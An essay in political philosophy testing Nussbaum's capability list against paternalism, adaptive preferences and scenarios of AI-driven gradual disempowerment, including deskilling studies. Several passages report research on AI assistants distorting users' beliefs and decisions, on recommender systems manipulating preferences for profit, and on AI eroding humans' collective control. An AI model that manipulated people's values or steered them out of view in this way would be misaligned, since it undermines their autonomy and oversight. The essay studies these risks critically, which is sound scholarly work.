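Nussbaum and Sen reject Arneson's policy because they value choice highly. For some items on the list, there is a further reason to agree with them. A person forced to go to church is not worshipping, and nobody can make two people be friends. This reason doesn't apply to health, since a vaccine works just as well on someone who didn't want it. There, Nussbaum has to rely on the claim that adults are entitled to run their own lives, even badly.

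Many people will accept that claim, but it doesn't follow from the idea of a capability. In *Capabilitarianism*, Robeyns says that a capability theory of politics need not endorse political liberalism, the view that political principles should not rest on any one conception of the good. So Arneson could use capabilities to measure people's opportunities and still want the state to improve how they live. Nussbaum's list is more open than his theory because she gives more weight to choice, which is itself a judgement about what matters.

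### What happens when officials apply the list?

A theory that respects choice might still lead to policies that don't. Deneulin (2002) argues in *Perfectionism, Liberalism and Paternalism in Sen and Nussbaum's Capability Approach* that policies based on the approach cannot avoid promoting one conception of the human good.

One reason to agree with her is that officials can't observe opportunities directly. Nussbaum infers that people in Gujarat have political capabilities from the fact that many take part in politics, and admits that it seems hard to do otherwise. An education ministry will likewise judge an evening class by how many people attend. If few do, it will probably try harder to get people to attend, and soon it will be promoting the functioning rather than the capability.

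The ministry could avoid this by finding out why people stay away. Suppose a class has places for forty women and ten come. Of the thirty who don't, eighteen say it clashes with their work and twelve say they have no interest. The ministry should move the class to another time for the eighteen and leave the twelve alone. If it measured success by attendance, it would treat all thirty the same way.

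Deneulin could answer that the ministry has chosen to pay for a reading class rather than a pilgrimage, but any government with a limited budget has to make such choices. Reading is also useful to people who disagree about nearly everything else, including those who want to read scripture. So the policy promotes something that many conceptions of the good share, rather than one particular conception. Deneulin herself asks how far the fear of paternalism is legitimate, and doesn't assume that every perfectionist policy deprives people of their freedom.

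### Who decides what people have reason to value?

Sen has no fixed list, but he describes capability as the freedom to lead lives that people have "reason to value". Sugden (2006), in *What We Desire, What We Have Reason to Desire*, sees this as a threat to liberty. If adaptation can distort a person's desires, and the standard is what she has reason to desire, somebody must judge her reasons. Sen leaves that judgement to democratic discussion. Sugden sides with John Stuart Mill, who linked people's wellbeing to their freedom to act on whatever desires they have, given a fair starting point.

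Suppose a town decides, after a long and civil debate, that people have reason to value libraries and football pitches but not amusement arcades. The council then closes the arcade. When a man who spent his happiest evenings there complains, the council gives his actual desire no weight. It replies that he has lost no capability, since the arcade wasn't something he had reason to value.

Mozaffar Qizilbash replies in *Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach* (2011) that this objection succeeds only on a narrow reading of Sen, and that Sen would criticise that reading for leaving too little room for liberty. He adds that Nussbaum, whose work Sugden cites as evidence, follows Mill in leaving people free to act on whatever desires they have as long as they don't harm others. Wells also counts Sugden among the philosophers who have dismissed Sen's claims too quickly because they misread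 him.

The council may decide that arcades are not important enough to subsidise, but it was wrong to treat that judgement as a reason to close one. A capability theorist who separates what the public should fund from what it should allow can accept Sugden's warning and still insist that the public should pay for schools.

Mill's view also requires some judgement of value. It would treat Devi fairly well, because she would get a fair share and could spend it however she liked. But somebody would have to decide whether a fair share is larger for a person who can't walk, and whether it includes schooling for a child who doesn't want any, and they could hardly do so without a view about which needs are important. Sen's democratic discussion has a similar limit, because people can't take part unless they can reason and speak freely. He therefore has to treat those capabilities as valuable before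 anyone votes.

### Judging, offering and compelling

Foltin (2025), in *Problém autonómie subjektu v Nussbaumovej teórii spôsobilostí*, finds a tension between Nussbaum's respect for choice and the normative content of her list. Emotions, play and relations with other species may look like parts of an Aristotelian picture of the good life, and he asks who has the authority to impose it. He also worries that a majority could set a threshold which is too low for minorities. And he thinks Nussbaum tacitly assumes that people will choose well. She has an answer for children, but not for adults who keep choosing things that undermine their own capabilities, such as an unhealthy way of life. (Whether people can keep an option when they have lost the ability to use it is a separate problem.)

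Part of this tension disappears once we distinguish between judging a person's situation, offering her something new, and compelling her to change. A doctor can think that a patient eats badly, and offer to help, without forcing him to change his diet. Nussbaum doesn't need to assume that adults choose well, because she can say that a man who ruins his health has chosen badly and that nobody has wronged him.

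Whether an offer can be paternalistic depends on what paternalism is, and Foltin mentions two accounts. According to Gerald Dworkin, it means interfering with someone's liberty against her will for her own good, so merely offering Meena a reading class can't be paternalistic. According to Seana Shiffrin, it means failing to respect a person's autonomous judgement, so the ministry's reason for opening the class matters. Meena has reason to feel insulted if the ministry opened it because it thinks women like her don't know their own minds, but not if it did so because everyone should have the chance to read.

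When the list does justify compulsion, the state usually compels one person for the sake of another. For example, police may stop a husband from locking his wife in, or a court may make a convent release a nun. Such laws need a justification, but they are not paternalistic towards the people they restrict. Compulsory schooling is paternalistic towards children, which is why Nussbaum treats it as an exception.

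Offers can still do some harm. Taxpayers must pay for them, and a new option can make an old way of life harder. Once most women in Meena's village can read, the shopkeeper may put up a sign instead of telling customers the prices, which makes shopping harder for the women who can't read.

### Khader's deliberative method

Foltin also asks who may decide whether a woman who follows a restrictive custom has chosen it freely or has adapted. Khader argues in her 2011 book that an outsider can't decide this alone. Her method is openly perfectionist, because it starts from an idea of basic flourishing, but it is also deliberative. An outsider who thinks that people have adapted should treat this as a suspicion and examine it with them, asking what the preference does for them, whether it harms their flourishing, and whether they would keep it in better conditions. If something needs to change,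 they should help decide what.

Suppose an aid worker notices that the women of a village eat last and eat least, and suspects that they have learned to think they deserve less. The women tell her that they eat as much as the men after the harvest, and go without only in the lean months so that their children can eat. They haven't adapted in Khader's sense. They need more food, and lecturing them on self-respect would be useless and rude.

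The women might instead have said that women need less food, and changed their minds after a nurse weighed them and explained why they were so tired. Or they might have listened to the nurse and still preferred to eat last, as a religious duty. The aid worker could then still think the custom is bad for them and make sure that food is available, but she would not be entitled to force them to eat.

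This method can still go wrong. Women may not speak freely when their husbands or mothers-in-law are listening, and they may tell an aid worker who brings money whatever seems likely to keep it coming. The aid worker, like the theorist who keeps setting answers aside, may also keep asking until she hears what she expected, unless she decides beforehand what would make her give up her suspicion. But even an imperfect conversation is better than judging the women from a distance, and they have a claim to enough food before the conversation ends.

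### How much value does the list contain?

The list depends on many value judgments. It assumes that each person is an equal whose life is her own, and that health, safety and education are important enough for others to pay for. It also gives a special place to practical reason, which Nussbaum says should pervade all the other capabilities, together with affiliation. She thinks that if people are well nourished but have no say over their own health, we are looking after them as we look after infants. A person who believes that women should obey their husbands, or that children belong to their community, can't regard the list as neutral.

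The charge of perfectionism is most convincing for two items on Nussbaum's list, play and living with other species. People with very different ideals could accept her point about the "double day" of paid work and housework, but her further claim that play is part of a worthwhile life is a claim about the good life. She gives people who don't already care about living with other species less reason to include it.

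However, a conception of the good is supposed to help a person decide how to live, and the list gives very little help with that. Agnes couldn't have used it to decide whether to enter the convent. It doesn't rank her life above or below that of a banker who plays golf, if both could have lived otherwise. The list is therefore better described as a partial view of what people may claim from one another than as a fixed conception of the good. It leaves room for most ways of life, but excludes those that can survive only if some members can't learn about alternatives or can't leave.

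## What verdict does the list give on values that AI has changed?

Nussbaum has good reason to discount the judgement of people who are ignorant, hungry or afraid. Some researchers think AI systems could change what people value even in countries where few people live in those conditions. People there might then be comfortable, approve of their new values, and still lack some of the capabilities on her list.

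### How AI could change a culture

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces their participation, without any AI system seizing power. Culture here includes beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. The paper draws on the theory of cultural evolution, in which ideas and customs compete to spread. Until now, every idea has needed people to carry it. Ideas that badly harmed their carriers tended to disappear along with the communities that held them, which roughly limited how harmful a culture could become.

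AI systems could remove this limit, because they can write, recommend and discuss ideas themselves. Culture might come to favour ideas that AI systems easily understand and pass on, whether or not these are good for people. It might also change much faster. Companies already test different versions of content to see which keeps people looking. AI systems could do the same with stories and political creeds, and find people's weaknesses before societies learn to guard against them. Opting out might not be practical. Kulveit and colleagues compare being without an AI system to going to court without a lawyer.

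In the milder outcome they describe, which they consider "not obviously bad in and of itself", human art and custom flourish but people have little power to steer the culture as a whole. Many Indigenous peoples in North America are in a similar position today, with better tools and wider audiences for their art but a marginal place in modern states. In the worse outcome, people neither understand nor benefit from most of the culture around them, and a harmful ideology can keep spreading without human believers.

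It is not obvious how to judge values that AI has changed. Kulveit and colleagues call a society aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want, but they note that culture shapes what people want. If AI systems changed people's wants and then satisfied them, the society would count as well aligned by that definition. They believe we can still study how a culture affects human welfare. A capability list offers one standard for doing so.

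This difficulty is central to Sahoo's *Memetic Capture* (2026). He argues that people notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop counting, but that cultural loss is "self-concealing" because culture forms the preferences people use to judge it. They would experience their new values as what they want. AI could change their values by producing most stories and songs, by choosing which ones people see, and by replacing the friends, teachers and opponents with whom people work out what they think. Sahoo concludes that boycotts, public consultations and elections won't reliably prevent this, and he wants citizen assemblies to set rules in advance.

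He is right that a survey of satisfaction could not detect such a loss. But the absence of complaints can't be evidence of a loss, because people whose culture had changed for the better would not complain either. Treating contentment as a symptom repeats the sect's reasoning about the contented bachelor. To show that a population has lost something, we need a standard independent of its present preferences.

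### Would people let it happen?

Sahoo says that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but the only work he cites for this dates from 2014. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) collects more direct evidence. In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, altering their feeds changed the emotions they expressed. In a randomised study before the 2018 American election, people who deactivated Facebook followed the news less, became less polarised and reported higher wellbeing. Other research found that generative AI improved individual creative works but made them less varied as a group.

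So these systems can change what people express and produce, but none of the studies shows a lasting change in values. The people who felt better without Facebook had not become content by using it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios don't specify the social mechanisms that would produce them. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, and leave out how people interpret a new technology, organise against it, and sometimes change its course. For example, English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–12, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to follow different paths because their institutions differ.

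This is a fair criticism of the forecast. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes one mechanism, in which institutions come to see human deliberation as an expensive delay and cut it out, but it describes a world around 2049 that nobody can yet observe. Jedlička's historical examples, however, mostly involve people defending their livelihoods, and Sahoo agrees that people would notice that loss. The examples tell us less about whether people would resist a change in their own tastes. Jedlička also mentions reactance, the tendency to push back against a threat to one's freedom, but people have to notice the threat first.

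So the forecast may well be wrong, but what the list would imply about a society of this kind doesn't depend on how likely such a society is.

### Does the argument from adaptation transfer?

Sen and Nussbaum explained some people's contentment as a way of coping with hardship. That explanation doesn't fit Ilse, a hypothetical woman with a good income, excellent health care and no interest in politics. She has talked to an AI system every day since childhood, and it has never given her a reason to be interested.

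Neither definition of adaptive preference clearly covers Ilse. She never had to rid herself of a painful wish for political power, so hers is not a case of sour grapes in Elster's sense. Khader's definition requires that the preference formed in conditions bad for basic flourishing, but Ilse grew up safe, well fed and well taught. Calling a culture run by AI a bad condition in itself would assume what the diagnosis was meant to prove.

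Manipulation might explain Ilse's indifference to politics better than deprivation does. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, points out that an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, criticise the usual justification of recommender systems, that they give users what they prefer, and argue that researchers in the field have no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. If a company made Ilse indifferent because indifferent people watch more advertisements, she has a grievance even if she is rich. But manipulation explains only some cases, because the changes that Kulveit and colleagues describe can happen without anyone intending them, and parents, teachers and novelists also change what people value.

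The capability theorist doesn't need either explanation. Like the two women who had no wish to read, Ilse has a claim if she lacks the opportunity, whatever made her indifferent. So the moral step of the argument from adaptation still applies to her.

But the argument is less persuasive about Ilse than about the women in Andhra Pradesh. Hardly anyone doubts that clean water is important, and those women would not have gone back to the old supply. A reader may doubt, though, that a woman as comfortable as Ilse needs a say in government. Telling him that political control is on the list won't convince him, so a defender of the list has to argue for why it belongs there.

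### A rich and contented society

Suppose Ilse lives in Orvia, a country where AI systems have done most of the work for twenty years and every household has a generous income. The table gives Orvians' average life satisfaction and a score out of ten for each of Nussbaum's capabilities. The threshold is 6 for all of them. (Real capabilities can't be measured so neatly.)

| | Year 0 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|
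| Life satisfaction | 6.5 | 8.2 |
| Life | 8 | 9 |
| Bodily health | 7 | 9 |
| Bodily integrity | 7 | 9 |
| Senses, imagination and thought | 7 | **5** |
| Emotions | 6 | 8 |
| Practical reason | 7 | **5** |
| Affiliation | 7 | **5** |
| Other species | 6 | 8 |
| Play | 6 | 9 |
| Control over one's environment | 7 | **4** |
| Average of the ten capabilities | 6.8 | 7.1 |

Satisfaction and the average of the ten scores have both risen. But a surplus in one capability can't make up for a shortfall in another, so Orvians now have a claim of justice concerning the four capabilities in bold. The scores measure opportunities, so a fall in a score means that something has become harder to do, not merely that people have lost interest in it.

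Orvians may still think and publish what they like. But all their news comes through two AI systems, which decide what each person sees and keep no record of what they leave out. Ilse is perfectly able to weigh evidence, but if she doubts a story she has no other source to check it against. She has the internal capability for thought without the combined one. (Whether she would keep the ability through twenty years of not using it is a separate problem.)

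Practical reason has suffered because Orvians need an AI adviser to see a doctor or use a bank. Ilse's adviser learns what she approves of and suggests plans and acquaintances to match. She can turn down any suggestion, but she can't find out why the adviser made it. She also rarely meets anyone who lives very differently from her.

Ilse comes across far more ideas than a medieval peasant did, but that doesn't show she is above the threshold, because the peasant was probably below it too. It is harder to say how much contact with alternatives is enough, since nobody encounters them all. A reasonable minimum might be that Ilse can learn about other ways of living, find out the reasons for the advice she gets, and switch the adviser off without losing her doctor. Orvia fails at least the last two conditions.

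Many Orvians prefer AI companions to human friends. That choice alone changes what they do but not their capabilities. But friendships and choirs depend on other people wanting to take part. If 3,000 adults in a town like to spend their evenings in company, and one in a hundred of them would join a choir, the choir has thirty singers. If only 600 still go out, it has six and probably closes. Nobody has forbidden the six to sing, and their neighbours did nothing wrong by staying at home. The state doesn't owe anyone a choir, but if friendships, clubs and marriages decline in the same way, people who want human company will no longer be able to find it.

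Orvians may answer that their companions give them all the affiliation they need. Ratti and Graves (2025) note in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* that technology can change how people understand a capability as well as whether they have it. Social media, for instance, have influenced what people think a personal relationship is. Orvians who interpret affiliation in a new way might give themselves a 9 for it. But Nussbaum's item is about living with and for others, and whether an AI companion is one of those others depends on what the companion is, not on whether Orvians have got used to it.

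By Nussbaum's standard, Orvia met its obligations in year 0 and no longer does. That doesn't mean its people are worse off overall, because her list sets only a minimum. Sen would report both the longer lives and the closed politics, and might find more gained than lost. The list requires changes such as independent sources of news and a right to see a doctor without an adviser, but it doesn't require Orvians to like their companions less.

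### When only tastes change

In Pelland, a neighbouring country, satisfaction has risen by the same amount and people's tastes have changed in the same way. Pellanders read novels by AI systems, spend their evenings with AI companions and seldom vote. But they have independent newspapers, and they can switch off their advisers and still see a doctor. Enough people go out that anyone who wants human company can find it. When a policy annoys voters, they turn out and the government changes course. All ten capabilities are at 6 or above.

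The list gives no grounds for objecting to Pelland, even if visitors find the place dreary. Sahoo would probably be alarmed by it. He proposes an index of human influence on culture, which is a weighted average of four scores:

- the human share of the work that people widely read, watch and hear;
- the human share of decisions about what reaches them;
- the amount and depth of contact between humans, as opposed to contact with AI systems;
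- the diversity of what AI systems produce and select, compared with human culture.

If these scores for Pelland fell from 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 to 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, the equally weighted index would fall from 0.90 to 0.35. Under Sahoo's rules, regulators would have to step in if any one score fell far enough within a year.

Such an index could be a useful warning, since Pelland's choirs may be the next to close. But a low score isn't an injustice in itself. If Pellanders can write and publish novels whenever they like but prefer to read those by AI systems, a government that tried to change their reading habits would be promoting one conception of the good.

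This is harder to accept if a company deliberately made Pellanders lose interest in one another. If the company hid what it was doing, they could not properly reflect on their own plans, and practical reason would be below the threshold after all. But if the company announced its aim, and people didn't mind and could easily have avoided its products, their capabilities would be intact. A critic would then have to object on other grounds, perhaps that nobody should try to change people's characters for profit.

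### Votes without control

Orvia's lowest score is for control over one's environment, although its citizens still vote. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit means of control, such as voting, from the implicit influence people have because a state depends on them. Governments have needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they have had a reason to educate people and listen to them. If AI systems do the work and taxes on AI profits fund the state, elections may continue after that reason is gone.

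The list assigns capabilities to individuals, which makes the loss hard to see. Each Orvian can vote, speak and stand for office as before. No single voter ever had more than a tiny chance of deciding a national election, so a measure of one person's influence would show almost no change.

The change appears only when we look at voters together. Suppose that in year 0 most voters opposed 100 government plans and the government dropped 70 of them. In year 20 most voters opposed another 100 and the government dropped 5. A single vote made practically no difference in either year, but the majority got its way 70 per cent of the time in year 0 and 5 per cent in year 20.

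We could say that the Orvian people has lost a collective capability. Ruan speaks of the capabilities of "persons and communities", and *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (2026) describes institutions that still function although people can no longer build collective power through them. But Nussbaum has good reason to start with individuals, because a village may run its own affairs well while its women have no say in them.

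The list can capture the loss without attributing capabilities to groups. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that a democratic state arguably requires "a system of collective control in which individuals equally share". If Ilse's political capability is a share in the control that citizens have together, it shrinks when that control shrinks, even if she still has an equal share. Like the woman who lives 200 kilometres from a polling station, she then has the right to vote without the combined capability.

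No people directly controls all its institutions, and most are happy to leave some decisions to judges or central bankers. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) suggests that citizens can delegate lawmaking and remain in charge as long as they can understand, criticise and replace their representatives, or organise around them. Orvians would fall short of this standard if they could replace their ministers but not the AI systems that made the ministers' decisions.

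A more attractive version of Orvia is harder to judge. Suppose its government uses an AI system to work out what citizens want, and follows the majority's wishes 95 times out of 100. Orvians now get their way more often than they did in year 0. But they have no control if they can't make the government follow their wishes when the system misreads them or officials change the system's instructions. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* adds that voters decide how their own preferences are quantified, whereas an AI system does it for them in ways that are hard to interpret.

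The list therefore condemns even this Orvia on political control. Ilse may ask why she should care, since the government nearly always does what she wants. A defender of the list could reply that she depends on the government's goodwill, as Vasanti depended on her brothers' loan, and that being an equal citizen means more than getting what one wants. These are good reasons, but Ilse can fully understand them and still not be persuaded.

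### What do chatbot users approve of?

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for disempowerment in real conversations. They analysed 1.5 million consumer chats with Claude, an AI assistant, from a week in December 2025. The paper gives Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, as the affiliation of both Sharma, who led the project, and McCain. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. One model filtered out those that were clearly irrelevant, and a more capable one rated the rest as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" for three risks:

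- that the assistant would distort the user's beliefs about reality;
- that the user would leave moral judgements to the assistant;
- that the user would leave personal decisions or actions to it, such as what to write to a partner.

More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale.

Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 76 of every 100,000 conversations, and each of the others appeared in more than 10 of every 100,000. But about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

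The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who sent a message the assistant had written and then said "it wasn't me". They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, but no case of distorted value judgements. They warn that they may have missed cases, because their method relies on users recognising the harm in the same conversation. Sahoo would expect people not to recognise it. But the researchers would also have found no cases if the assistant had not distorted anyone's values, so the result supports neither view.

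Users' ratings are more informative. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down, approval was above average for conversations with a moderate or severe risk, and for those in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Approval was well below average where there were signs of distorted actions or value judgements, but regret was often one of those signs. People who rate conversations may be unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Still, the ratings give some reason to doubt that users' approval shows an assistant is good for them.

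Sharma and colleagues measure disempowerment without a list of capabilities. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, or that her value judgements and actions don't fit her own values, and they say that this concerns "outcomes, not capacities". A man who sends an apology written by an AI assistant and regrets it is disempowered by their measure, even though he could have written his own. If Ilse knows how Orvia works and sincerely does not care about politics, her indifference fits her values, so she may not be disempowered. Sharma and colleagues could reply that those values are not authentically hers, but they would then have to explain how to tell which values are.

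*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures disempowerment differently. It compares what a person could have achieved without an AI adviser with what she can expect with one, and judges both by the values she started with. If the first is worth 10 to her and the second 7, she has lost 3. The paper leaves changes in values themselves to future work. If we applied this measure to them, Ilse's later approval could not cancel a loss, but neither could anyone else's. The boy who wanted to drive trains would count as worse off for becoming an accountant, even if he was glad of the change.

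*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) measures a person's power by her ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, whatever she wants, so it doesn't rely on either her old or her new values. This measure would register Ilse's lost options without anyone having to defend a list. But some abilities are worth more than others. Ratti and Graves give the example of the capability to become a hitman, which nobody would think a government should promote. A measure that treats all goals alike can't show why losing that option matters less than losing a doctor.

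### Using capabilities to assess AI

Some writers apply the capabilities approach to AI systems. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) used it to analyse how AI systems benefit people. Ratti and Graves hold that an AI tool is ethically controversial when it harms central capabilities, and they propose examining conversion factors to find out whether it does. A program that predicts heart disease, for example, does little for the health of a patient who can't get to a hospital. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests AI models in a similar way. Each scenario specifies a person's circumstances, and the model has to recognise them and give advice the person could follow.

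An assessor who looked at one tool or one piece of advice at a time would miss some of what went wrong in Orvia. Each companion may be good for its owner, but the choir closes only because so many people have companions. The assessor would also have to consider the companions' combined effects.

Ruan's theory is broad enough for that. It defines the value of a system or institution as the difference it makes to the lasting capabilities of people and communities to flourish, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Below certain thresholds, gains elsewhere can't compensate for a loss, so Orvia's excellent hospitals would not make up for its closed politics. The theory also counts people's ability to refuse, leave and revise their aims as part of value.

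Ruan's account of flourishing goes further than Nussbaum's list because it counts how well people actually live as well as what they are able to do. If Pellanders could easily make friends but never did, Ruan might see a loss where Nussbaum would see a free choice. The account's dimensions of flourishing currently include spiritual and planetary wellbeing, and more can be added.

*Optimising for Flourishing* (2026), a companion work on measurement, starts from six domains, one of which combines happiness and life satisfaction. Orvia would score very well on that domain. Under Ruan's thresholds, though, the extra satisfaction could not make up for the control Orvia's citizens have lost. In Pelland, where nobody is below a threshold, any rise in satisfaction would count as a gain, even if AI systems had produced it by changing what people want.

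## What if people keep an option but lose the ability to use it?

Nussbaum's list gives no grounds for objecting to Pelland, because people there could still do the things they have stopped doing, such as reading an independent newspaper, arguing with a councillor or spending an evening with a neighbour. But some abilities fade when people don't use them. A woman who has relied on an AI system for twenty years to read and weigh arguments for her may find that she can no longer follow an independent newspaper.

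Losing an ability through disuse is awkward for an approach that protects opportunities and lets people decline them. A monk who fasts today can still eat tomorrow, but someone who declines to read for long enough may lose the ability to read. Nussbaum notes that people usually acquire an internal capability by some kind of functioning, and may lose it if they have no opportunity to function. Her remark covers a prisoner whose jailers keep him from books. But the loss comes from disuse, so a person who has plenty of books and never opens them may lose the ability too.

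### Losing an option in Sen's model

In Sen's model, a person's capability set Q depends on the goods she could obtain (X) and the ways she could use them (F). With one small addition, the model can describe a person who keeps an option but loses the ability to use it.

Nora, a Pellander, objects to her town's building plans, which are public. She can read a plan and work out her own objection (f1), or give the plan to an AI assistant that writes an objection for her (f2). In year 1 she can do either, and she chooses f2 because it leaves her Saturday free.

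Sen's model describes a single moment. To follow Nora over time, we have to let the way she uses goods this year affect which ways she can use them next year. Suppose f1 requires a skill of at least 5 out of 10, and Nora starts at 10 but loses a tenth of her remaining skill each year she doesn't practice. Her skill falls to about 5.3 after six years and 4.8 after seven, when she can no longer use f1.

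| | Year 1 | After seven years | If the assistant then disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods (X) | Plans, paper, assistant | Plans, paper, assistant | Plans, paper |
| Ways of using them (F) | f1 and f2 | f2 | Neither |
| What she can achieve (Q) | Reasoning out an objection, or having one sent | Having one sent | Neither |

The town has hidden nothing from Nora, and each plan contains as much information as before. But F no longer includes f1, so Q has shrunk. Nora made the same choice seven times, and each time a capability theorist would have wanted the state to respect it. Checking only whether the plans were public would not reveal a problem, and neither would a survey of satisfaction.

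Ruan thinks the central economic problem after human-level AI will be turning abundant intelligence and production into things people can actually do and be. Nora has access to more intelligence than any objector before her, but she can do less with a building plan.

### Does using AI make people less skilled?

The rate at which Nora's skill fades is invented, but there is evidence of real loss. The best-known comes from endoscopists, doctors who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that in late 2021 began using an AI system to spot growths on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system arrived with 648 that the same doctors did without it in the three months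 after.

All 19 doctors were experienced, having each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Yet the share of unaided examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true fall could be small or large.

Something other than AI may have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, though the fall remained after the researchers allowed for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the system arrived, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The doctors still found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez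 (2026) treats the result as a signal for others to test.

A Norwegian trial has since tested something close to it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes how 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

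| Doctors | What they had to find | Before AI | Unaided, after using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced (Poland) | Adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced (Norway) | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced (Norway) | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant, and the less experienced doctors' apparent gain almost vanished once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. Those doctors had reached 39.5 per cent with AI switched on, so their improvement seems to have depended mostly on the AI.

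Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, suggest that the loss may be temporary. But their trial could have missed a modest loss. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and doctors who are still learning would normally improve over two years, which could hide some decline.

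Other studies of colonoscopy are fairly reassuring. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year study of 53 endoscopists. Those who were already good at finding adenomas kept getting better at it without AI, while the weaker ones did not change significantly. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better work on their own afterwards, though the study included only six doctors.

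Experiments with students give clearer evidence of harm, but to learning rather than to skills people already have. In a randomised experiment that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a version designed to give hints, or only their books and notes. The students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than those with books on the practice problems, but 17 per cent worse in an exam without AI. The hints largely prevented this harm. The students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, so their own impressions would have been a poor guide to what they could do.

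Wharton's *Are We Being Deskilled by AI?* describes a related study in which people learned about a subject from either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search and then wrote advice on it. Independent evaluators found the ChatGPT group's advice less persuasive, even when the facts were identical. Natali (2025) reviews the evidence in medicine, calls the failure to learn "upskilling inhibition", and worries about trainees who never face a hard case alone.

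None of this shows what would happen to Nora. The Polish doctors had used AI for about three months, and finding polyps is a much narrower task than judging an argument. To find out, we would need studies that follow people for longer, which Natali also calls for.

### Ferdman's structural argument

Someone might tell Nora that if she wants to keep her skills, she should use them. Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, thinks this asks too much of individuals. She distinguishes skills such as basket-weaving and coding, which people may be able to lose without harm, from core human capacities: to know, to create, to form relationships and to exert one's will. Her argument goes roughly like this:

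1. Developing and exercising the core capacities is part of a flourishing life.
2. People develop them slowly, by practice, and usually from others who show them how and teach them why it matters.
3. Most people practise what their surroundings invite them to practise. We can't expect them to be "virtuous superheroes" who do it regardless.
4. AI systems can take over so many everyday activities that little in people's surroundings invites them to practise.
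5. People's capacities then weaken. They also come to value those capacities less, so fewer people are left to teach and encourage the next generation.

Ferdman concludes that society should provide places that encourage practice, such as libraries and community centres, and judge AI tools by whether they leave people opportunities to practise.

Her first premise is openly perfectionist, so Nussbaum can't build a political principle on it. But Nussbaum could replace it with the weaker claim that people need these capacities to think, plan and live with others at the threshold level. The argument would then support keeping everyone's capacities above a minimum, but not developing them fully.

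The fourth premise is the least certain. Ferdman cites the Polish study among others, but no study has shown a whole range of capacities declining together. She grants that washing machines freed people from drudgery, and that people who leave their planning to an assistant may exercise their minds elsewhere. She worries about an assistant that is companion, moral adviser, life coach and butler at once, because it would leave people fewer places to exercise their minds.

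The last step matters most for judging a population that approves of its own change. A person who has never reasoned her way through a difficult plan may not see why anyone would want to, so we can learn little about the worth of reasoning from her lack of interest. The last step also weakens the reply that Nora has only herself to blame. If she had grown up among people who met to argue over building plans, she might have kept going to the meetings. Like the last singers in the choir, she can't bring the others back by choosing differently.

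### Is an assisted ability one's own?

If Nora's assistant writes excellent objections, has she lost anything important? A man who can't walk but has a wheelchair still has the capability to get to the library, because a combined capability always includes outside conditions. Nussbaum also allows a surrogate to supply part of the internal capability for some people with cognitive disabilities, for instance by voting on their behalf, so she can't hold that an ability must be entirely inside a person's head. But she makes this allowance for people who can't develop enough ability to choose for themselves, and Nora could develop that ability.

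The man in the wheelchair decides where to go, and he knows at once if the chair turns left when he steers right. An online forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, gives a contrasting example in which someone isn't particularly empowered because an AI system hands her a remote control to the universe without telling her what the buttons do. The post also says that people who use AI for all their coding need not be disempowered, and it suggests testing whether someone is merely rubber-stamping an AI system's decisions by sending her some that she ought to reject.

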